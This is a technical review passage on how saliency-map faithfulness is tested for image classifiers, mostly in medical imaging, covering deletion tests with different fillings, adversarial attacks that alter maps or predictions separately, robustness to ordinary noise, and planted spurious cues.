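A good way to control for the effect of seams is to transplant other patches too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* swapped text markers, which its saliency maps had highlighted, between X-rays with and without COVID-19. It then compared the change in output with the changes from swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Any effect of the cutting and pasting itself would appear in both. For edited photographs, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) uses an even better replacement, the same pixels from the unedited original. The nearest equivalent in medicine is an earlier scan of the same patient, which most datasets don't contain.

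Transformers, unlike convolutional networks, can instead use attention masking, which needs no filling. For example, if three patches have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the network converts these into attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the first patch sets its weight to 0 and raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Masking it in every layer prevents any of its content from reaching the output.

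### A breast MRI model with four kinds of removal

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three fillings. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The network was a transformer that processes each slice of a scan and then combines the slices.

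The network labelled only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly and had an average AUROC of 0.73. For malignant lesions the AUROC was 0.81, but the network still missed 47 per cent of them. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this modest accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, since a faithful map should describe a poor network as accurately as a good one. They also say it is unclear whether their ranking of methods would hold for stronger networks.

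Each test removed 5 per cent of the patches at a time. The software had standardised the brightness of the scans, so "black" and "white" were values far outside the range of any test scan. The third filling was the scan's own darkest value. The table gives deletion scores, averaged over the three classes, for four of the methods and for removal in random order. Gradient Attention Rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to produce a separate map for each class. Grad-SAM also combines attention with gradients.

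| Removal by | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-SAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black filling | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| White filling | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.373 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.377 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 0.417 |

With black filling, Grad-CAM scores 0.347 and random order scores 0.355, and their confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random order. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scores 0.336 and random order scores 0.512, a gap 22 times as large. Both tests use the same network, scans and maps, so the difference comes entirely from how they remove patches.

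The black scores are also all close to one third, between 0.346 and 0.358. A network's probabilities for three classes add up to 1, so if black patches make it give the same output for every scan, the average over the classes must be 0.333. The first point of each curve, measured before any removal, raises the area slightly above that. Nearly identical curves would also explain the narrow confidence intervals. The network probably stopped responding to the scan almost as soon as the first black patches appeared.

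Grad-CAM's score is almost the same in both rows (0.347 and 0.336), but the score for random order changes. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM scores would think that the two tests agreed, even though one of them cannot distinguish Grad-CAM from chance. A deletion score is therefore nearly meaningless without a random baseline from the same test.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test removes patches. However, the differences between the two best methods are tiny, and the order of the rest is fairly stable, with Grad-SAM ahead of HiResCAM in every row. They also say that methods perform similarly to random order with fixed fillings, which is true of black but not of white, where Grad-CAM leads by 0.077. For GMAR, another method, the paper gives two different scores for the same test with attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445. The strongest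 result in the table is that the differences between methods nearly disappear with black filling.

The proof by Draelos and Carin covers networks that end in a single fully connected layer after the mapped layer, so HiResCAM's poor results do not contradict it. In a transformer, information from one patch can spread to all the others before it reaches the output.

Many studies don't compare their results with removing pixels in random order. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, tested Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout on four transformers, using 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasounds. They state that Grad-CAM consistently performs better, but their tables show Gradient Attention Rollout with the better deletion score in four of eight comparisons. For one transformer, Swin, removing the pixels that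 Grad-CAM rated highest on the blood cell images left an average probability of 0.82. A random baseline would have shown whether that is worse than chance.

When researchers do include random maps, the results vary. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2024) restored pixels to blurred brain MRI slices and chest X-rays, and found that random masks sometimes outperformed established methods. *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification* used microscope slides of lymph nodes, and found that every method clearly beat random maps on deletion and insertion. Removal tests can therefore distinguish a useful map from a random one, but researchers have to check that they do so for the network in question.

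### Maps for one class and maps for all

Some maps depend on the class and others do not, which affects their scores. Suppose a breast scan contains a harmless cyst on one side and a tumour on the other, and the network responds to both. A Grad-CAM map for "malignant" should highlight the tumour. An attention map is the same for every class, so it may highlight both. The deletion test tracks the probability of "malignant", so the attention map scores worse whenever it ranks part of the cyst above the tumour, even though it may correctly show that the network uses the cyst.

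To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues built class-agnostic versions of the class-specific methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. These are the deletion scores with attention masking:

| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes, or without a class |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
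| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Attention of the last layer | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Attention rollout scores far worse than Grad-CAM's map for one class (0.413 against 0.336, where lower is better) but better than Grad-CAM's averaged map (0.475). Grad-CAM's advantage in the usual comparison therefore comes partly from using the class being tested. The averaged versions also use absolute gradients instead of setting negative values to zero, which may explain some of Grad-CAM's decline. Poolpol and colleagues do not claim that their averaging is the best possible.

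The right comparison depends on the question. If a doctor wants to know why the network reported cancer, a map that cannot separate cancer from a cyst should score lower on the test. But a test that tracks a single class is wrong for either kind of map when the question is which parts of the scan the network uses at all.

### Eleven methods on eleven datasets

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, including CT, retinal scans, microscopy, skin photographs and ultrasound. They used the convolutional network ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with text. They averaged each method's rank across six measures, including deletion and insertion, and used only images the networks had classified correctly.

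No method ranked first with every model. SmoothGrad came first overall with ResNet-50 but second to last with ViT-Base. Grad-CAM came first with ViT-Base, and occlusion came first with CLIP. Results from photographs also did not always carry over to medical images. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT, on a scale from 1 (best) to 11 (worst). Good results on photographs are therefore little reason to choose Grad-CAM for CT.

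The ranks are less exact than they look. Grad-CAM's average rank on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is 4.50 instead of 2.67 when calculated from the scores in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. It still ranks worse on CT, with an average of about 8.1. Two of the six measures have identical values in every row, although their definitions differ, so the average counts one result twice. The supplement also marks two medical datasets on which ResNet-50 put all test images into the same class, which leaves little for a map to explain.

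The individual scores are more informative than the ranks. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). Kowsar and colleagues included a version of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths as a lower bound, and even that did better on deletion (0.082). They explain that restoring the regions Grad-CAM highlights raises the model's confidence quickly, but that its coarse maps also include much that is irrelevant.

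The shape of a map may affect its test scores as much as its accuracy does. Grad-CAM highlights one connected area, so insertion restores a recognisable piece of the photograph, while deletion removes a single piece and leaves the rest intact. Methods that score single pixels scatter their highest values, so deletion leaves small gaps across the whole photograph. These gaps could confuse a network even if the map were wrong about which pixels matter. The two tests would then favour different kinds of map for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

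In the breast ultrasound results with ResNet-50, the deletion score was higher than the insertion score for six of the 11 methods. Plain gradients, for example, scored 0.915 on deletion and 0.855 on insertion. The network thus stayed very confident while the test removed the pixels that were supposed to matter most. It is more likely that the network gives a confident answer even when very little of the scan is visible than that the maps ranked the pixels backwards. If so, the scores mainly measure how the network responds to damaged images.

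### Training the model on the gaps

Better fillings make a damaged image look more natural, but they do not ensure that the network knows how to treat it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this a formal requirement. They call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: the attribution must predict the change in output before anyone makes the edit. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the score and $\Delta$ the actual one, then

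$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance fixed in advance. The second is validity: the network must have been trained on the altered states that the test uses, or at least explicitly prepared for them.

Agreement is a stricter requirement than a good deletion score. In the four-patch X-ray, removing patch A lowers the probability by 0.40. A map that predicted a fall of only 0.10 but ranked A first would still get a good deletion score, though it would fail the agreement condition at a tolerance of 0.05.

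Madsen and colleagues satisfy the validity condition with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns to reconstruct text in which some of the words are masked. Missing words are therefore familiar to the model, so removing one to measure its effect does not create an unfamiliar kind of input. One could similarly train an image classifier on scans with randomly masked patches, but the result would hold only for the kind of gap in the training data. Deletion curves continue until 100 per cent of the patches are removed, and a network that had learned to cope with 20 per cent missing might still react oddly when 80 per cent are gone.

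The requirement rules out most published removal tests, because they examine finished networks that were not trained on images with such gaps. It also applies to attention masking, which keeps foreign brightness values out of the breast MRI network but still makes it classify a scan with pieces missing. Poolpol and colleagues do not report training the network for that. The larger difference between Grad-CAM and random order is good evidence that masking improves on black filling, but it does not establish that the resulting scores are correct. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier usually cannot retrain it, so it would have to ask the manufacturer for a version trained with masked patches.

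### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in words, so there is no single class probability to track. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead measured how likely the model was to give its original answer after they altered the image. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Such a model can predict many words from the preceding ones without using the image, so they rescaled the results so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image 100.

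Gong and colleagues' maps add up the direct contribution of each image patch to each word of the answer. On a dataset of captioned photographs, removing the 5 per cent of pixels that these maps rated highest lowered the score from 100 to 71, while removing the 5 per cent rated highest by Grad-CAM lowered it only to 86. When 30 per cent of pixels were removed, the scores were 50 and 78 respectively. Gong and colleagues had warned that their maps might be less faithful than those of slower methods because they ignore indirect contributions, but their maps did best in this deletion test. The comparison did not include removing pixels in random order, so it does not show how much better than chance any of the maps are.

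The insertion results were much less clear. On a second dataset, OpenPSG, restoring the top 5 per cent of pixels to a blank image produced scores between −12 and −3 for all seven methods, meaning the model was less likely to give its original answer with the supposedly most important pixels than with the blank image alone. A few fragments on a blank image may mislead the model or be unlike anything it was trained on. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation had the lowest score at 5 per cent but the highest at 30 per cent, so a method's ranking can depend on how many pixels are restored.

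Gong and colleagues then reward the model during training when its maps overlap with regions that people have marked as relevant. The brain tumour results of Akter and colleagues are a reason for caution, since maps that overlapped more with the tumours did not score consistently better on removal tests. Finding out whether the reward changes what the model relies on would require running the removal test before and after this training, with the same marked regions and a random baseline both times.

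## Tests that change the map and the prediction separately

Removal tests visibly damage the image, so their scores depend partly on how the network responds to the damage. Other researchers change the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice and look for images where either the map or the prediction changes but the other doesn't. The map lacks robustness if only the map changes, and lacks sensitivity if only the prediction changes.

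### Moving the map and keeping the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks that change the saliency map while keeping the network's label the same. They took 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network, had classified correctly, and adjusted the pixels step by step to make each map as different as possible from the original. In their examples, no pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. For a photograph of a lorry, they moved the highlighted area from the lorry to a cloud above it. The attacks worked on plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest to change.

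For comparison, they also raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels at random. On average, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-rated pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterwards, but the overall shape of the maps did not change much. In a speckled map, the highest ratings can move to neighbouring pixels while the same object stays highlighted, so the count of shared pixels exaggerates the change a reader would see.

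Keeping the label is a weak condition, because the probability can still change a good deal. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, required all the network's outputs to stay nearly constant, and they chose the new map in advance. Their procedure searches for a slightly altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

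where $h$ is the map, $g$ the network's outputs and $\gamma$ the weight on keeping the outputs the same. For each of six methods, they altered 100 photographs so that each received the map of a different, randomly chosen photograph. The label never changed, and the outputs typically shifted by about 0.001. In one demonstration, the heatmap spells out the words "this explanation was manipulated". The attack also worked on guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly react when the network's weights become random.

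### Why a map can move on its own

The gradient of a network's output with respect to the image gives the direction in which the output increases fastest. The image can change in ways that leave the output the same but change this direction. The direction changes gradually if the output is a smooth, gently curved function of the image. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region, and a small step across a boundary between regions can change the gradient's direction completely.

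A network with two pixels and one ReLU is enough to show this:

$$S = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

For positive inputs, the output is simply the larger of the two values.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | Shapley values, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1.01 | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.01) | (0.50, 0.51) |

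Each pixel changes by 0.01 and the output stays the same, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients maps switch from highlighting one pixel to highlighting the other. Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, barely change because they also account for what each pixel would contribute without the other.

Both gradient maps are correct. At the first input, a tiny change to the second pixel has no effect. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue that the maps correctly show the network's local sensitivity before and after each of their attacks, and that the network is what is fragile. This justifies the formula but not the usual way of reading the map. A reader of the first map would conclude that the network depends only on the first pixel, yet setting that pixel to 0 lowers the output by just 0.01, because the output then depends on the second pixel.

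Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the direction in pixel space that changes the map fastest with the one that changes the prediction fastest. For 1,000 small photographs, the two directions were nearly at right angles. Almost any two directions are in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result is not very surprising, but it means an attacker has plenty of room to change either the map or the prediction and leave the other alone.

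Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, along a surface of constant output, the direction of the gradient can change by no more than the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled. They therefore propose computing the map from a version of the network with rounded edges, in which a smooth function replaces each ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

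In the two-pixel network, the gradient for the first pixel becomes $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$. With $\beta = 1000$, where the activation is almost a ReLU, the gradient drops from 1.00 to 0.00 between the two inputs. With $\beta = 1$, it drops only from 0.5025 to 0.4975. Values of $\beta$ around 1 largely restored the original maps of manipulated photographs. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, but it needs a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 passes.

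A smoothed map is the gradient of a smoother function than the one used for the diagnosis. It describes the network's response on a coarser scale, which may be closer to what a reader wants to know, but the theory does not guarantee that the map will change when the prediction changes suddenly.

Adversarial training smooths the network itself. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) used it to train a classifier for three types of skin lesion. The classifier's gradient maps looked sharper and lay mostly on the lesion, although some still highlighted hairs. The researchers judged the maps by eye, so the study does not show whether the maps had become harder to manipulate.

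### One picture, two number scales

Some maps change when the software merely stores brightness differently. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used images of digits in which black was 0 and white was 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the subtraction. The adjusted network had the same weights and gave the same output for every digit. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed identical, but the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 changed.

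A single pixel with brightness 0.5 and the score $S = 3x$ shows why. Gradient times input is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. After the shift, the pixel has the value −0.5 and the score is $S = 3x + 3$. The score is still 1.5, but gradient times input is now −1.5. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 also gives −1.5, because 0 now stands for white instead of black. A baseline of −1, which now stands for black, gives 1.5 again.

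The Integrated Gradients map changed because its baseline changed from black to white, and the reader was not told. Something similar can happen with CT, whose standard scale assigns −1,000 to air and 0 to water. On that scale, gradient times input gives no colour to anything with the density of water. If the software adds 1,000 to every value, air loses its colour instead. Two programs could therefore display different maps for the same scan and the same prediction. Kindermans and colleagues also added a chequered pattern to the digit images instead of a single number, and the pattern then appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps even with a black baseline.

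### Attacks on chest X-ray models

In the tutorial *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call for both map sensitivity and map robustness. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested both on medical images.

The researchers used 191,229 frontal images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They kept 202 images for testing and used the rest for training and validation. They trained two common networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect five findings: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Each network had an average AUROC of 0.88. The seven saliency methods included XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions of the image.

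For the sensitivity test, Zhang and colleagues altered each X-ray to flip the prediction while keeping the map as close as possible to the original. For the robustness test, they kept the prediction constant while pulling the map towards a square in the top right corner of the image. By contrast, when Foote and colleagues attacked their tumour classifier without constraining the map, the maps changed along with the predictions.

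The table gives the results for DenseNet-121, averaged over the five findings. In the robustness test, the AUROC stayed at 0.88 for every method.

| Method | Sensitivity test: AUROC after the attack | Sensitivity test: SSIM with the original map | Robustness test: SSIM with the original map | Robustness test: SSIM with the corner square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
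| Gradient times input | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 0.01 means that the attack almost completely reversed the network's ranking of the X-rays. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1 to 2 per cent, but the maps still had an SSIM above 0.76 with the originals. Results for ResNet-152 were much the same, and a third network, trained on a collection of 7,022 brain MRI images, led to similar conclusions.

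Both attacks worked on SmoothGrad. Its maps moved to the corner about as easily as plain gradient maps did, and they stayed in place when the predictions collapsed. Grad-CAM maps were the hardest to move to the corner, but they ended up less like the originals than any other method's maps.

Because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, its attributions must add up to 4.6 less than before when the probability falls from 67.1 to 2 per cent, which corresponds to a fall in the score from 0.71 to −3.89. Spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, that difference is less than 0.0001 per pixel. The map could therefore look much the same to a reader, who sees its colours but not the sum of the attributions.

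### Prediction-saliency correlation

Zhang and colleagues introduced the prediction-saliency correlation to express both properties as one number. For every image, they measure how much the prediction changed and how much the map changed, then compute the Pearson correlation between the two measurements across images. They measure both changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is 0 if they are identical. A map can be treated as a distribution by dividing its values by their sum. A correlation of 1 means the change in the map increased linearly with the change in the prediction, and 0 means the two had no linear relationship. Zhang and colleagues regard values above 0.5 as high.

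Suppose that the predictions for four X-rays change by 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 and their maps by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.3 and 0.15. Subtracting them leaves (−0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3) for the predictions and (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05) for the maps. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

$$r = \frac{0.015 - 0.01 - 0.01 + 0.015}{\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.01}} \approx 0.20$$

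The value is low because the map changed as much for the X-ray whose prediction stayed the same as for the one whose prediction changed by 0.5.

The study's abstract gives a maximum of 0.25 for the sensitivity test (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for the robustness test (0.0 to 0.25). The detailed results contain slightly higher values, 0.26 and 0.13. The intervals are wide partly because the test set is small.

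The correlation ignores the size of the changes. If every map in the example had changed a hundred times less, too little to see, the correlation would still be 0.20. In the real data from the sensitivity test, the Integrated Gradients maps changed less for DenseNet-121 than for ResNet-152 (an SSIM of 0.88 against 0.84), but the correlation was much higher for DenseNet-121 (0.25 against 0.04).

The design of the tests also partly explains the low correlations. In the robustness test, the optimisation keeps every change in prediction close to zero, so the prediction changes vary too little to correlate much with the map changes, however much the maps change. The SSIM values are better evidence for this test. The correlation would be more informative if it were measured on a mixture of ordinary input changes, only some of which affect the prediction.

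### Worst cases and ordinary scans

Zhang and colleagues searched for and found images in which the map or the prediction changes without the other. An unchanged map therefore doesn't guarantee an unchanged prediction, and a changed map doesn't guarantee that the prediction has changed. Someone who can tamper with scans could use this to hide a manipulated diagnosis behind a normal-looking heatmap. But because the search targeted such images, it provides little evidence of how often the map and prediction change separately on scans that nobody has tampered with.

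Their experiment with a commercial vendor's research prototype was closer to ordinary use in one respect, because they had no access to the model's architecture or weights. They optimised the X-rays on three models of their own, then fed them to the prototype, which produced its own heatmaps. Across four findings, the prototype's average AUROC fell by 8.6 per cent, while its maps had an SSIM above 0.88 with the original maps.

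This result is weaker than it looks, because a minority of X-rays could account for a fall of that size while most predictions hardly changed. Where the prediction hardly changed, the map should stay the same, so those X-rays would keep the average SSIM high whatever happened to the rest. The published examples include large changes in probability with similar maps, but there are only four of them. A correlation between changes in prediction and changes in the map across all the X-rays would have been more useful here than in the other tests, because the changes in prediction varied naturally.

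The tests also depend on the alterations being hard to see. Two physicians, with 15 and two years of experience in chest imaging, trained on 150 labelled pairs of original and altered X-rays, then tried to pick out the altered image in each of 270 pairs. The more experienced physician was right in 121 pairs (44.8 per cent) and the other in 63 (23.3 per cent). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are difficult to spot and suggest that experience helps.

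However, both readers scored below the roughly 135 correct answers expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a score as far from 135 as 121 about one time in ten, but 63 is almost nine standard deviations below 135, too far to be explained by guessing. If the reader who scored 63 had to choose an image every time, they picked the original in 207 of 270 pairs, so they could see a difference but mistook the original for the altered image. Alternatively, the readers may have been allowed to answer "cannot tell", with such answers counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues do not address the below-chance scores in their discussion. The test therefore does not establish that the alterations were invisible, and it provides no evidence that experience helps, because neither reader scored above chance.

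### Maps under ordinary noise

Scans vary in brightness, sharpness and compression even without adversarial changes. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing AI explanations, recommends first checking whether a heatmap stays consistent under such small changes, and illustrates this with mammograms. A high consistency score can be misleading, however. Eigen-CAM, one of the two methods in the mammography example, doesn't use the class to produce its heatmap, so the heatmap can stay the same even when the prediction changes.

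*CAMEO* (2026), on diagnosing skin conditions, added faint random noise to 3,000 training images and compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after. The average SSIM was 0.758, and 24.8 per cent of the images fell below 0.7, the paper's threshold for an unstable map. Zhang and colleagues treat almost the same value, 0.76, as a sign that maps stayed alike. The two studies use different images and networks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they show how much calling maps "similar" or "unstable" depends on the reader's expectations.

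How much a map changes also depends on the kind of noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for an infected blood smear that changed comparatively little under severe blurring but markedly under severe random noise.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of ten methods on eight networks and three medical datasets (skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays). They lowered the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise, which makes an image grainy. The table gives averages for ResNet-50 on the skin photographs. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently.

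| Change to the image | Accuracy | SSIM, Grad-CAM | SSIM, Grad-CAM++ | SSIM, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | – | – | – |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Repetto and colleagues conclude that explanations change considerably even when accuracy holds. Under lower contrast, the SmoothGrad maps in this table do change considerably, but the Grad-CAM maps change little. The result also depends on the network. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, accuracy stayed at 0.93 under lower contrast, but the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps was only 0.60.

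SmoothGrad's maps changed by the same amount whether accuracy fell by 1 percentage point or by 18, so the size of the change did not indicate whether the network was still working. Grad-CAM's maps changed more when accuracy fell. Ranking the methods by stability alone penalizes Grad-CAM for this, although it may be the correct response. The averages cover all test images, so they do not show whether the maps changed more for photographs whose predicted diagnosis changed.

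The ranking also depends on the similarity measure. Besides SSIM, Repetto and colleagues used pixel-by-pixel distance and a measure of their own. Their measure blurs both maps slightly before comparing them, so that a highlight can move to a neighbouring pixel without much penalty. Under ordinary noise, Grad-CAM++ did best on SSIM and on the blurred comparison, while SmoothGrad did best on pixel distance.

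They also attacked the maps of 100 images per method, changing no pixel by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels. On skin photographs, SSIM fell to 0.27–0.33 for plain gradient maps and 0.62–0.84 for SmoothGrad maps, depending on the network. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, kept an SSIM of at least 0.96 on retinal scans. These results are better than SmoothGrad's on the chest X-rays, where Zhang and colleagues steered its maps into the corner. A map that changes little under one attack may still change a lot under another with a different target or more steps.

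Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, separated the images whose prediction changed from those whose prediction did not. They altered photographs in ordinary ways, such as blurring, brightening, rotating or flipping them. Consistency is the average SSIM between the maps when the predicted class stayed the same, after undoing any rotation or flip. Sensitivity is 1 minus the average SSIM when the class changed. They also counted changes in the prediction that came from training the network further. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

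$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A more useful comparison is a method whose maps change by the same amount whether or not the prediction changes. If its average SSIM is $s$ in both cases, its COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which can't exceed 0.5.

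Across five datasets, none of them medical, Grad-CAM had the highest average COSE of seven methods, at 64.7 per cent. Integrated Gradients had 61.3, SmoothGrad 57.9 and Grad-CAM++ 54.6. All of these exceed 50 per cent, so on average the maps changed more when the prediction changed. This may partly be because a strong blur is more likely than a weak one to change both the prediction and the map, even if the map does not follow the prediction. Daroya and colleagues found that sensitivity rose and consistency fell as changes in brightness, colour or sharpness became stronger. Grad-CAM did much worse in some settings. Its COSE was 44.0 per cent with ResNet-50 on photographs of 200 bird species, which often differ only in small details. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas hide such differences.

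## Tests with models known to use a misleading cue

Planting a cue in the training data is the most direct way to test whether a saliency map shows what a network relies on. For example, researchers might print a hospital tag only on training X-rays that show an enlarged heart, so that a network can score well by detecting the tag. They then confirm that the network depends on the tag and check whether its saliency maps mark it. They can also compare maps for the same X-ray with and without the tag. If adding the tag reverses the prediction, the map should change and mark the tag.

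### Making sure that the network uses the cue

A network may ignore a planted cue, so researchers have to check that it relies on the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a cue in one class. They then took images that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the planted cue. If it switched in more than 85 per cent of cases, they considered the network dependent on the cue. To qualify as sound, a network had to stay below 10 per cent for every class and every cue.

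Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, designed a task that a network can do accurately only by using the cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. Because the birds no longer predict the label, a network that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time, so a network with 95 per cent accuracy must be using the watermark.

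In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues published a dataset in which the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird, and they assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on this dataset could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both. A map that marked the animal might therefore have been correct.

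A model can also use the absence of a cue as evidence. If only diseased patients' X-rays have a tag in one corner, an empty corner indicates a healthy patient, and a correct map may highlight that corner although there is nothing in it. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attributions anywhere the cue could have been.

### Tags, stripes and lines

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays from children in five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The misleading cues were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They tested four saliency methods by comparing each map with an ideal one that marks only the cue. The table gives the average SSIM for the hand X-rays, where "faulty" networks depend on the cue and "sound" ones do not.

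| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, image with tag, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, image with tag, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty network, image with blur, against the ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Faulty against sound network, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

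Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first row that the methods can reveal a visible cue if the user already suspects it. The user also needs an image that contains the cue and a map for the class that the cue predicts.

However, SSIM is a poor measure of whether a map marks a small tag. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, and two blank patches have an SSIM of 1, so a map that is blank over half the image could score about 0.5 without marking the tag. Adebayo and colleagues note that the maps for the hand X-rays were quite faint, which may have raised all their scores for the tag. The share of the attribution that falls on the tag would have been more informative.

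In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays after adding one of three cues to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive images: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area at the bottom. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion. The AUROC rose with that proportion and was almost 1 at 100 per cent, so the networks most reliant on the cue scored highest.

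For each map, Sun and colleagues calculated what fraction of the cue's pixels were among the 10 per cent with the highest attributions. A random map would score about 0.1 and a perfect one 1. They also tested the maps' sensitivity by comparing maps of the same X-ray with and without the cue. Both measures used only images for which the cue had reversed the model's prediction, so the two maps of each X-ray should have differed.

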